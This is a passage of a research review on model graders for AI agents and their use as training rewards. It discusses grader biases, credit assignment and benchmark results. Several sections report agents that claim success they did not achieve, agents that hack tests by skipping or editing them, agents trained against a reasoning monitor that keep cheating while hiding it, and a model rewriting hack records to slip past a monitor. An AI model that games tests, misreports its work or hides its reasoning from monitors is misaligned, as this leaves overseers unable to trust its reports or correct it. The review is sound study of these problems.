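|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
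| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 |

Removing the closing message raised the graders' average only from 0.53 to 0.56, and one of the five got worse. Removing all of the agent's text helped even less. The closing message was evidently not the main problem, and the graders also struggled with something else, perhaps with working out from the tool results what the database should have contained.

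The information was at least partly there, since a simple classifier trained on word patterns reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Its advantage is hard to interpret, though, because Advani had identified false successes by the wording of their closing messages and true successes only by their results. That selection could itself have created the differences in wording that the classifier detected, although hiding the 30 most predictive words barely lowered its score. The classifier also needed training examples from the field it was tested on, and scored below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse.

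Advani's second experiment provides less evidence about leniency than it first appears to. It used 200 runs from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as payments and email, and showed graders the agent's calls to the software. All 200 runs had failed, but the agent claimed success in half of them and reported failure in the other half. The best AUROC for separating the two groups was 0.54. A score near 0.5 doesn't show that the graders missed the failures, because a grader that recognised all 200 as failures with equal confidence would also score 0.5.

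A preliminary test by Advani gives more direct evidence that an agent's own account of a failed run can sway graders. Confident claims probably explain some of the leniency but, given the removal tests, are unlikely to explain most of it.

People can also miss an error in a pleasant conversation. In one example from *GAUGE* (2026), an agent told a customer that it had changed all the requested T-shirt orders when it had missed one. A panel of people still gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7 for satisfaction. In another example, a person gave a mathematics tutor 10 out of 10 for a solution with the answer 165, although the tutor's own working (30 passes by each of 11 players) gives 330. A model grader spotted that mistake. These examples don't show how common the problem is, and the T-shirt panel was rating satisfaction rather than success.

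### Length, fluency and model family

Research on written answers has identified many other possible biases. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists several, including preferences for longer answers, answers that cite authorities and the grader's own output. It is less clear how far these preferences apply to agent runs.

Graders agree less with automatic checks on longer runs, but length itself may not be the cause. Sun and colleagues compared eight graders with the automatic checks of the desktop benchmark OSWorld. On runs longer than 16 steps, agreement fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of failed runs that graders accepted rose from 20% to 37%. But longer runs usually involve harder tasks, and the last five screenshots show less of a longer run. Some disagreements probably also come from errors in OSWorld's checks, like those Dong and colleagues found. In the controlled experiment in *SeekJudge*,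 adding meaningless images did no harm.

Longer work may not always get a better grade. *LUCID* (2026) found that when GPT-5-mini graded individual steps of written reasoning, it underrated calculations, which tend to be the longest steps, by 14.6 percentage points. Calculations also differ from other steps in ways besides length, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

The evidence on fluency is similar. *Double-Helix Co-Training for Computer-Use Generator and Verifier Models* warns that graders can favour fluent model behaviour, but its abstract presents this as a reason for a new training method, not as a finding. For written answers, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both model and human graders. A comparable test for agents would keep the actions the same and vary how well the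 agent writes about them.

A grader's preference for its own model family is harder to measure, because that family's agents may really be better. The grader is biased only if it favours them by more than their true success rates justify. *OSReward* instead reports agreement between graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 for two graders from the same family and 0.71 for two from different families. Mixing families therefore does little to diversify a panel of graders, but these figures don't show whether a Claude grader scores Claude agents more generously.

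*The Silent Judge* provides a controlled test of how stated authorship affects graders. They most preferred texts labelled "expert", followed by those labelled "human", those labelled "LLM", and finally texts of unknown origin. A developer can avoid this influence by removing the agent's name from the record, but the grader might still recognise a familiar style.

### Does a known result affect the judgment of the steps?

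Holistic graders usually read the whole record before judging any part of it. The record often shows how the run ended, and a good ending may make the earlier steps look better than they were. Psychologists call this *outcome bias* and have studied it in people for decades.

The classic experiments are in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988). In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a heart condition had forced a man to stop working. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Each student read two versions, placed far apart in the questionnaire, one in which the operation succeeded and one in which the man died. The instructions were to rate the quality of the thinking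 behind the decision.

The physician knew the same things in both versions, so the ratings should have been the same. But students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs, lower in 9%, and the same in the rest.

The students may have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with bets decided by a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could have inside knowledge. One man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Students also thought better of a man who took the certain $200 if they learned that he would have lost the bet.

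After their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether results should count in rating a decision. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but all four had rated the successes higher. Here too, people's accounts of their own judgment were a poor guide to what had influenced it. In a later experiment, Baron and Hershey used a decision's ratings only from participants who said its result should not count, and still found a bias of 2.9 points on the 60-point scale. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication of the first experiment with 692 online participants, provides further evidence that results affect how people rate decisions.

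One explanation is that a result draws attention to the arguments it seems to confirm. When a patient dies, the risk of death stands out as a reason against surgery. Baron and Hershey found evidence for this in only some cases, so it can't be the whole explanation.

They also point out that a result can be legitimate evidence. If a grader doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reason to think a bad decision more likely. The same holds for a grader that sees only a few screenshots of a run. But a grader with the complete record needs to infer much less from the result, because it can see what the agent had read before each action.

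Human annotators usually know how the run ended too. The quality ratings in *OSReward* cover only successful runs, so they can't show whether the same steps would have been rated lower in a failed run. Knowing someone else's conclusion may also affect annotators' judgments, as when some changed their labels after reading the Universal Verifier's verdict.

No one appears to have published a version of Baron and Hershey's experiment with model graders and agent trajectories, though one may exist. The closest idea in the literature on model graders is "fallacy oversight", the term *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* uses when a grader ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at whether the final result is correct. This overlaps with outcome bias but is not the same, because a grader that fails to notice a bad step would pass it whatever the result, while a grader with outcome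 bias judges the same step differently when the result changes.

The experiment would be easy to run at the refund desk. Two records show the agent issuing a refund without an eligibility check, and they are identical up to that point. A later entry then shows that the order was eligible in one case and ineligible in the other. The grader rates only the decision to issue the refund without checking, on the basis of what the agent knew. The bias is

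B = (average rating when the order was eligible) − (average rating when it was not).

Since the decision was the same, B should be 0. A control condition without the later entry would show whether good results raise the rating, bad results lower it, or both.

Some graders are told to use hindsight. *DENSE* (2026) prompts its grading model to judge each action by its contribution to the whole trajectory, so an action that looked reasonable should get a different label if later events undid it or made it redundant. This makes sense for finding which steps helped, but it is a poor way to judge whether the agent acted sensibly, because the agent couldn't know what would happen next.

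### Summed reward and regret

The difference between a good result and a good decision also appears in mathematical models of how people compare stretches of behaviour. The dominant model assumes that people add up the reward in each stretch and tend to prefer the one with the larger total. If R(A) is the total reward in stretch A, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)])).

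When the totals are equal, the probability is one half. Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead compare each stretch with the best that the agent could have done. The shortfall is called *regret*:

G(A) = the sum, over every action in A, of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a).

Here V\*(s) is the highest total reward that an agent can expect from state s onward, and Q\*(s, a) is the highest it can expect if it first takes action a. An action that keeps the best course open adds nothing to the regret, and a mistake adds whatever it can be expected to cost. People then tend to prefer the stretch with less regret:

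P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[G(B) − G(A)])).

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a follow-up paper, gives an example of two stretches that each have a total reward of −2, although one has a regret of 4. To get the same numbers in a corridor, suppose that an agent starts five steps from the exit and each step has a reward of −1. In stretch A it takes two steps toward the exit, and in stretch B it takes two steps away. Both have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts no preference. But A has a regret of 0, while B has a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model predicts that people will prefer A about 98% of the time.

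In the refund example, the two models can rank the same pair of runs in opposite orders. Suppose an eligibility check costs 1, a wrongful refund costs 50, and 10% of orders are ineligible. Skipping the check then has an expected cost of 5 and making it costs 1, so skipping it has a regret of 4.

| Run | Total reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checks, order is eligible | −1 | 0 |
| Agent skips the check, order is eligible | 0 | 4 |
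| Agent skips the check, order is ineligible | −50 | 4 |

If the order is eligible, the summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer the careless run about 73% of the time, because it avoided the penalty for checking. The regret model predicts that they will prefer the careful run about 98% of the time. Regret is the same for both careless runs, since the agent made the same decision without knowing whether the order was eligible.

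That holds only if the calculation uses what the agent knew at the time. A grader that already knows the order was eligible could reason that skipping the check was best. This would reverse the ranking, giving the careless run a regret of 0 and the careful one a regret of 1.

Knox and colleagues found that the regret model described human preferences better than summed reward did, but it does not describe everything people do when they judge decisions. The man who bet on an 80% chance of $300 made the same choice whether he won or lost, so his regret, as the model defines it, was the same. Baron and Hershey's students still rated the two cases 14 points apart. People may compare behaviour with the best available course and still let luck affect the comparison.

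Developers use such comparisons to infer which rewards would explain people's preferences. Knox and colleagues found that the choice of preference model affects how well the resulting reward function performs. A developer who assumes that people added up rewards, when they were judging decisions, can therefore infer the wrong rewards from accurate labels.

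## What happens when the judgment becomes a training reward?

A holistic grader gives one score for a run that may contain fifty actions. When that score becomes a reward, the training algorithm needs a rule for passing it on to individual actions. The most common rule gives every action in the run the same credit or blame.

### From one score to every action

Write π(a | h) for the probability that the agent chooses action a after the history h, meaning everything it has read and done so far. The probability of a whole run is the product of these probabilities and those of the environment's responses:

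P(τ) = π(a₀ | h₀) · π(a₁ | h₁) · … · π(aₙ | hₙ) · P(responses).

Training changes the model's parameters, which affect only π. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a short calculation gives the direction in which to move the parameters to raise the average score:

∇(average score) = average over runs of R(τ) · [∇log π(a₀ | h₀) + … + ∇log π(aₙ | hₙ)].

This is the *policy gradient*. Each term ∇log π(a | h) is the change in the parameters that makes one action more likely. The score R(τ) is outside the brackets, so it multiplies every term by the same amount.

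Raw scores between 0 and 1 would push up the actions in bad runs too, only less strongly. Both *SWE-TRACE* and *SeekJudge* therefore use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. Each run gets an *advantage*,

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

which replaces R(τ) in the formula. A positive advantage makes every action in the run more likely, and a negative one makes every action less likely.

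Suppose the refund agent handles the same request four times. In every run it verifies the customer, looks up the order and reads the policy, but what it does after that differs from run to run.

| Run | What the agent does next | Score | Advantage of every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refunds without the eligibility check, writes a clear reply | 0.9 | +1.41 |
| B | Checks eligibility, refunds, writes a clumsy reply | 0.7 | +0.47 |
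| C | Stops | 0.4 | −0.94 |
| D | Stops | 0.4 | −0.94 |

The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.212, so run A's advantage is 0.3 / 0.212 = 1.41. The grader preferred A for its reply and overlooked the missing check. The algorithm receives only the overall score, so it reinforces the unchecked refund as much as the clear reply, and three times as much as the check in run B.

The advantages in a group always add up to zero. All four runs share the first three steps, so the adjustments to those steps cancel, and training changes only what differed between the runs.

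Some of the accidents also cancel out over many groups. If the agent writes clear replies equally often with and without the check, and the grader never notices the check, skipping it earns no advantage on average. Training then doesn't push the agent toward or away from checking. But anything that links skipping the check to higher scores upsets this balance. For instance, the phone-agent formula in the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* gave the careless refund 1.02 and the careful one 1.00 because the careless run was shorter. With that reward, training would favour the shortcut whenever the two runs appeared in the same group.

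### When the grader notices the fault

Now suppose the grader sees that run A skipped the check and lowers its score. The other three scores stay the same, but their advantages change too.

| Score of run A | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.41 | +0.47 | −0.94 |
| 0.8 | +1.26 | +0.70 | −0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1.63 | −0.82 |
| 0.3 | −1.00 | +1.67 | −0.33 |

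Deducting 0.1 from Run A's score hardly matters, because its advantage becomes negative only when the score falls below 0.5, the average of the other three runs. If the rubric treats the eligibility check as one small criterion among many, the grader can therefore record the fault correctly and training can still reinforce it.

At 0.3 the penalty works, but it discourages the clear reply and the refund equally. Only run A contains that reply, so no other run offsets the loss. Long runs rarely share more than their first few steps, so a penalty for one late mistake can discourage much sound work. Run A also now ranks below the two runs in which the agent gave up.

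Dividing by the standard deviation stretches the differences within a group to a standard size, whether or not they mean anything. The model grader at Scale AI gave three identical copies of one piece of work scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175. Used as rewards, those scores would have produced advantages of −1.36, +0.34 and +1.02. A constant error doesn't change the advantages, because if a grader adds 0.2 to every score, the mean also rises by 0.2.

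### Fitting a reward to each step

Instead of spreading one verdict evenly, a developer can look for step rewards that would explain the verdicts. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this for simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one. A neural network r̂ then learned to assign a reward to every step so that the totals predicted the choices:

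P(A over B) = exp(Σ r̂ in A) / [exp(Σ r̂ in A) + exp(Σ r̂ in B)].

This is the summed-reward model that Knox and colleagues later challenged. The network minimises

loss = −Σ log P(the choice the person made),

where the sum runs over all comparisons and a tie counts half for each side. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since even an obvious comparison sometimes gets a careless answer. The agent trains on the predicted rewards while people continue to compare its latest behaviour.

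At the refund desk, the method could separate the effect of the check from the effect of the reply. Suppose two runs differ only in the eligibility check, and people prefer the run with the check 90% of the time. The totals must then differ by ln 9, or about 2.2, and only the check can account for the difference. But if clear replies always came with skipped checks, no number of comparisons between such runs would show whether people liked the clear reply or the skipped check.

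Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips of one or two seconds. By their account, earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. With clips, Christiano's team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. But if a clip showed a refund without the steps before it, a grader might not be able to tell whether the agent had checked eligibility.

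Clips of equal length also avoid a problem that would arise with whole runs. Adding the same constant to every step's reward does not change the difference in total reward between two such clips, so the comparisons cannot determine that constant. Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero. Agent runs vary in length, so a constant that is too high would reward the agent for taking extra steps.

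*SOLAR-RL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides up a score for the whole run differently. It compares each action of a phone agent with a human demonstration to find the first wrong step. It then shares the positive credit among the correct steps before that point, penalises wrong steps, and scales the rewards so that they add up to a target for the whole run. If the demonstration included the eligibility check, this method would credit the first three steps of run A and penalise the refund. But the method needs a demonstration to find the first wrong step, and it may treat a valid route that differs from the demonstration as a mistake.

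### A verdict that no sum can reproduce

Fitted step rewards can fail even with unlimited, accurate labels, because some verdicts cannot be expressed as a sum of rewards for individual steps. Suppose the order is eligible for a refund. After reading the policy, the agent either checks eligibility or skips the check, and then either issues the refund or refers the case to a colleague who will check it.

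| | Refund | Refer to a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Check | Acceptable | Unacceptable, because the agent had no reason to hand over an eligible order |
| No check | Unacceptable, because nobody had confirmed eligibility | Acceptable |

If each of the four actions (checking, skipping the check, refunding and referring) has a fixed reward, and a run's score is the sum of the rewards for its actions, then a refund must earn more than a referral for the acceptable run in the top row to outscore the unacceptable one. In the bottom row, it must earn less. No set of rewards meets both conditions, so no sum can even put these four runs in the right order.

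The solution is to let the reward for a refund depend on whether the agent has already checked. If each step's reward can depend on the whole history, the sum of the step rewards can match any verdict, because the last step can receive the full score and every other step zero. But rewards assigned that way don't identify which earlier step was at fault. Christiano and colleagues mention that a network with memory could represent rewards that depend on the full sequence of observations.

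Many safety verdicts depend only on the worst part of a trajectory. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang and colleagues let the worst unsafe episode determine the label, so good behaviour elsewhere cannot make up for it. *Double-Helix Co-Training for Computer-Use Generator and Verifier Models* applies a minimum in the training reward itself. A grader scores the steps, and the lowest score, or a smoothed version of it, becomes the reward for the run. A good run can then receive a low reward because the grader wrongly marked down a single step.

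How much this matters depends on the learning method. If scores are sums of fixed step rewards plus random noise, linear regression can recover those rewards from whole-run scores, as long as the actions occur in different combinations. The refund verdicts above are not such sums, so more data would not help. Chatterji and colleagues' theory of learning from one label per run assumes less. It uses a list of features of the whole trajectory, which could include "refund without a prior check". Their guarantee holds only if the list contains the right features and the labels follow the assumed probability curve. It also applies to the labels the learner receives, so if confident wording affects the grader's labels, the learner will discover that too.

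The policy gradient does not require any of these assumptions. Its derivation works for any score R(τ), including a minimum or a verdict that depends on order. But the gradient estimate is noisy because each action's adjustment also reflects everything else that happened in the run, and more happens in a longer run.

### Results for software agents

*SWE-TRACE*, from April 2026, combines a final-state check with a holistic score. After a software agent finishes a repair, a program runs the tests and a model grades the trajectory against a rubric. The rubric score s is the weighted sum described earlier and lies between 0 and 1. The criteria include whether the agent found the right files, made the right kind of change and kept to a reasonable number of steps. The reward is

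R = (1 − γ)·s if the tests fail, and R = γ + (1 − γ)·s if they pass,

where γ is between ½ and 1. With γ = 0.6, a failed repair earns at most 0.4 and a successful one at least 0.6. The rubric can rank repairs within each class, but it can never place a careful failure above a careless success.

The rubric's influence grows as the agent improves. When every run in a group passes, a reward based only on tests gives them all the same score, so the agent learns nothing from them, whereas the rubric still separates them. If three of four passing runs have the same rubric score and the fourth has a lower one, the three each get an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73, however small the difference in score.

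*SWE-TRACE* trained each of two models twice from the same starting point, once with the rubric and once without it. The table gives the share of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified that each version resolved.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Tests only | Tests and rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 37.8% | 36.2% | 38.9% |
| 30 billion parameters | 59.2% | 61.1% | 63.5% |

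When trained on tests alone, the smaller model ended up worse than it had started. Training with the rubric beat training on tests alone by 2.7 and 2.4 points, or 12 to 14 of the 500 issues. The standard error of a single success rate on 500 issues is about two points, so either gain could be partly luck, although both favor the rubric. The agents trained with the rubric also used about 10% less text per issue, as one would expect from a rubric that rewards a modest number of steps. These measurements don't show whether silent faults became rarer.

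### Results for phone and desktop agents

*Mobile-R1* (Gu, Ai and colleagues, 2025) trained a phone agent with 3 billion parameters in three stages. The agent first imitated annotated actions, then received a reward for each action that matched an annotation, and finally worked through whole tasks in an Android emulator. In the last stage, it made four attempts at each task, and GPT-4o read each complete run and gave it 0 to 4 points for coherence and completion. Gu and colleagues divided each run's total adjustment by the run's length, so an action in a long run changed the model less than one in a short run with the same advantage.

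The share of test tasks with every action correct was 24.4% after the first stage, 29.4% after the second and 30.6% after the third. The holistic reward added 1.2 points, or six of the 500 test trajectories. When Gu and colleagues skipped the second stage, the reward stopped rising and the agent performed no better than it had after imitation training. Whole-run scores seem to have been of little use to an agent that could not yet perform the basic actions. Gu and colleagues did not compare the holistic reward with a final-state reward, so we can't tell from this experiment which would have improved the agent more.

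Gu and colleagues also had three people regrade 30 of the runs. GPT-4o's score matched the human majority exactly in 21 cases and was one point off in the other nine, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92. Gu and colleagues argue that the ranking matters more than the exact scores, since the advantage depends only on comparisons within a group. That is right in principle, but they chose the 30 runs to cover all five score levels. Four attempts at one task by the same agent are usually much more alike, so they are harder to rank.

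*SeekJudge*, from 2026, has the comparison that *Mobile-R1* lacks. It trained desktop agents on tasks from OSWorld, using either the benchmark's own rules or a model grader as the reward. The *SeekJudge* grader combines a score for the whole run with scores for its N steps:

R = S + (2/N) · (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N).

S comes from the ratings of the trajectory, and each s is a fixed value for the type of step, from +0.15 for completing a sub-goal to −0.15 for a wrong action. Averaging stops the agent from increasing its reward by taking more steps, but it also reduces the effect of each fault in a longer run. An unchecked refund on an eligible order would probably not count as a wrong action, because the result is right. A grader might classify it as a step outside the correct workflow, which has a value of −0.05. That would lower the reward by 0.02 in a run of five steps and by 0.002 in a run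 of fifty.

For comparison, *SeekJudge* also trained agents with two older graders. CUAJudge reads many screenshots in a single request, while OS-Themis uses several model roles to criticise the run. Both returned only pass or fail. The table shows average success on held-out tasks in a web browser, presentation software and the operating system, with success always determined by OSWorld's rules.

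| Training reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules | 22.91% | 30.15% |
| CUAJudge | 24.50% | 25.11% |
| OS-Themis | 22.53% | 25.63% |
| *SeekJudge* | 27.99% | 31.63% |

Averaged over both models, agents trained with *SeekJudge* scored 3.3 points higher on the test tasks than agents trained on the rules, with a standard error of 1.15, even though the rules also decided the test scores. On the training tasks, the agents trained on the rules did best, possibly because they learned solutions specific to the 12 to 24 training tasks in each area. The test sets were just as small, and *SeekJudge*'s lead was 5.1 points for UI-TARS but only 1.5 for Qwen.

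The grader was not completely independent of the rules either. A small statistical model turns its ratings into S, and *SeekJudge* fitted that model to about 1,000 runs that OSWorld's rules had labelled. In a test on presentation tasks, success was 36.5% with a version fitted to other data, 38.8% with the original version and 30.4% with the rules. The rule labels therefore helped somewhat but can't explain the whole gain.

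The evidence that finer rewards help is mixed. On the same presentation tasks, training with a pass-or-fail version of the *SeekJudge* reward reached 35.9%, training with a continuous score reached 33.6%, and training with the continuous score plus the step average reached 38.8%. Repeated training runs vary by about two points, so the first two results are hard to tell apart.

*SeekJudge* also tested giving each action its own step score in addition to the score for the run, which should assign credit better. Test success changed by −10.0 to +10.3 points across the six combinations of model and area. On average, the variant was 3.4 points worse for UI-TARS and about the same for Qwen. Credit for individual steps helps only if the step labels are right. On *SeekJudge*'s own test of step labels, the trained grader found 33% of the erroneous steps, and fewer than half of the steps it flagged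 were errors.

### When the grader's score rises and success does not

While training Qwen3-VL-8B, *SeekJudge* graded every run with both the model that supplied the reward and OSWorld's rules. The agent received the rules' verdict only when the rules were the reward. The table shows how many percentage points each pass rate rose over 75 training steps.

| Grader used as the reward | Rise according to the grader | Rise according to the rules | Grader minus rules, at the start | Grader minus rules, at the end |
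|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SeekJudge* | 13.7 | 9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

Judged by the training score alone, training with CUAJudge as the reward was a great success, but the rules confirmed about a sixth of it. CUAJudge was stricter than the rules at first, with a pass rate 7.4 points lower, and ended up far more lenient. Its instructions hadn't changed, but the agent had learned to produce runs that CUAJudge accepted and the rules rejected.

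A test on a fixed set of runs would have given little warning. On OmniGUIRewardBench, which has rule-based labels, CUAJudge running on GPT-5-mini had a precision of 90.5%, higher than the 85.3% of the trained *SeekJudge* grader. Such a test measures errors only on runs that agents produced before being trained against the grader, and that training then steers agents toward the grader's remaining errors.

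The rules are sometimes wrong too, so not every disagreement is a false success. On the same collection, another model grader and the rules disagreed on 71 of about 1,000 runs. A person who didn't know which verdict was which agreed with the model in 48 of them. That suggests the rules are wrong on at least 5% of runs, which might explain much of the 4.2 points of unconfirmed improvement under *SeekJudge*. It is unlikely to explain the 25 points under CUAJudge, especially since the Qwen agent trained on that grader also did worse on held-out tasks than the one trained on the rules.

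### Why the two kinds of error do different harm

A grader's errors need not ruin training if they are random. Take the grader from the earlier example, which accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures. An agent that succeeds in a share p of its runs has an average score of

0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p.

The average still rises with p, so training still pushes the agent toward real success. The errors reduce the signal to 0.6 of what a perfect grader would give, and false positives and false negatives reduce it equally.

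Real grading errors cluster around particular behaviours. Suppose that an agent invents a confirmation number in a tenth of its failed runs, and that the grader accepts 95% of those runs but only 23% of other failures. The grader's overall false positive rate is still about 30%. But an agent that always invents a number scores 0.95 on average, which is higher than the 0.90 for an agent that always does the work. The important number for training is the highest acceptance rate of any wrong behaviour that the agent can learn to repeat, which can be much higher than the overall false positive rate.

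False negatives can cluster too, but training makes them rarer because the agent produces fewer runs like the successes that the grader rejects. When the grader accepts a failure, the agent produces more runs like it, and the grader has more chances to repeat the mistake. The agent may lose a good method when its successes are rejected, but it can still earn rewards with others unless the grader rejects every good method for a task. In that case, all the scores in the group are equal, the advantages are zero, and the agent learns nothing from that task.

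The two errors also matter most on different tasks. If all eight attempts at a task fail and the grader wrongly accepts one, that run gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, so the only run that training reinforces is a failure. If all eight succeed and the grader wrongly rejects one, the signs are reversed, and training still reinforces seven good runs. False positives are therefore most dangerous on hard tasks, where the agent seldom produces a real success to offset them.

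The desktop results don't support always choosing the strictest grader. OS-Themis was the strictest of the three throughout, and its gap from the rules hardly changed. Yet agents trained on it did worse on held-out tasks than those trained on SeekJudge, which began more lenient than the rules. A strict grader can limit false rewards and still distinguish good runs from bad ones too poorly for the agent to learn much. The number of false negatives matters less than which runs they affect. For example, a grader that rejects honest reports of a login wall and accepts invented successes trains the agent to lie.

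Developers need new evidence during training because training changes which errors matter. The second verdict in *SeekJudge* can provide this evidence as long as the second grader makes different mistakes and never becomes part of the reward. Christiano and colleagues instead kept asking people to compare the agent's latest behaviour and retrained the reward model on their answers. They found that this prevented the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

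## What changes when the grader also reads the reasoning?

A grader that sees only an agent's actions has to infer the reasons for them, but one that also reads the reasoning can often find those reasons written there. For example, a coding agent may write that a task looks hard and that it will try to skip some tests, then make an edit that looks like ordinary programming. However, if the score depends on the reasoning text, training may improve that text without changing the agent's behaviour.

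### Detection and reward

A developer can have a model, called a *monitor*, read the reasoning and report suspicious runs to people who investigate them. The developer can also use the model's verdict in the reward. The instructions and verdicts may be the same in both cases, but only using the verdict in the reward trains the agent to write reasoning that the model accepts.

Suppose the grader at the refund desk doesn't notice when the eligibility check is missing from the list of actions, but fails any run in which the agent writes that it will skip the check. The agent handles the same request four times.

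| Run | What the agent does | What its reasoning says about the check | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Checks, then refunds | That it will check | 1 | +1 |
| B | Refunds without checking | That it will skip the check | 0 | −1 |
| C | Refunds without checking | Nothing | 1 | +1 |
| D | Stops before the refund | Nothing | 0 | −1 |

The adjustments for skipping the check from runs B and C cancel out, and run A makes checking more likely, so training makes the agent somewhat more careful. But training also discourages the admission, which is the only difference between B and C. Over many such groups, the agent could end up with fewer careless runs, but the grader would recognise hardly any of them.

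If the grader sees from the actions that the check is missing, B and C both fail whatever the agent wrote, and the conflict disappears. Reasoning text therefore helps a grader most when the actions give too little evidence. In those cases, a reward based on the verdict also depends on the agent's wording.

Using the reasoning only for detection also has a drawback. A grader with the same blind spot and no access to the reasoning would pass runs A, B and C, so training would reinforce the shortcut until someone read the monitor's alert about run B and fixed the grader.

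Training changes the reasoning even when no grader reads it, because the score for a run applies to all the text the agent wrote. This favours reasoning that leads to rewarded actions. If the grader also reads the reasoning, training also favours reasoning that makes a good impression.

### What reasoning adds to detection

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested both uses at OpenAI. They first monitored what was then the company's most advanced model as it trained on coding tasks. The model had to add features to a code repository so that all the tests passed. It found two *reward hacks*, ways of scoring well without doing what was wanted, that worked in nearly every task. One ended the test program early, and the other made it skip tests.

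The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model with simple instructions to look for cheating. One version read the agent's actions and final outputs, and the other also read its reasoning. Once the team knew about the two hacks, they could find them with a text search and compare the monitors' verdicts with the search results.

| What the monitor read | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Precision, both |
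|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The monitor missed 40% of hacked runs without access to the reasoning and 5% with it. The precision figures are probably too low for both monitors, because they looked for any kind of cheating while the text search found only two kinds. The monitor that read the reasoning also flagged rarer hacks that exploited a weakness in a single task, and it flagged the skipped tests before the researchers noticed them. But the recall figures cover only two simple hacks, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor may have missed other, unknown hacks.

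The gain is far larger than in *OSReward*, where removing the agent's thoughts lowered graders' accuracy by only 1.8 points. Graders in *OSReward* judged whether the agent had completed a task, which the actions and screens often show. Baker and colleagues were instead looking for attempts to cheat, and a single line of code can be hard to classify without knowing why the agent wrote it.

### When the verdict enters the reward

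For their second experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced agent on tasks that were deliberately easy to cheat on. The agent could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers counted a run as cheating if the code passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. This measure didn't depend on the monitor. The monitor was again GPT-4o, but it now read only the reasoning text.

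One agent received a reward for passing the tests. It cheated more often as training went on, but it wrote openly about what it was doing, and by halfway through training the monitor caught almost every case. A second agent had to satisfy the monitor as well:

reward condition = the tests pass AND the monitor raises no flag.

The second agent solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than the first. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. A developer who had only the monitor's reports would have concluded that the cheating had stopped.

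Baker and colleagues also tried using the monitor as a filter after training. An agent attempted a task up to 32 times, until the monitor accepted a run. Early in training, the agent trained against the monitor did better than the filtered agent trained without it, producing more honest solutions without cheating more. About a quarter of the way through, cheating began to rise quickly among the accepted runs of the agent trained against the monitor, while the other agent's rate stayed low. By midway, the agent trained without the monitor often failed to produce an acceptable run in 32 attempts, which took a lot of compute but was visible to the developer.

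Baker and colleagues point out that cheating this simple could get past the monitor only because the monitor did not see the agent's actions. A holistic grader with the full record could have seen the edits to the tests, so the result applies most directly to faults that a grader can recognise only from the reasoning. Complex hacks may also be harder to carry out without explicit reasoning, although Baker and colleagues expect this difficulty to decrease as models improve.

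A test by Anthropic gives another reason to keep monitors out of the reward. In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, the company reported that a key part of its training monitor detected about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to raise a severe alert. One exception was a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grader model accepted it. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite records of hacks that the monitor had reliably caught. A single rewrite never brought a hack below the threshold for a severe alert. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40% of the hacks below the threshold. Anthropic considers this second setup unrealistically hard for the monitor because the company doesn't train agents against it, but such training would give agents similar repeated feedback.

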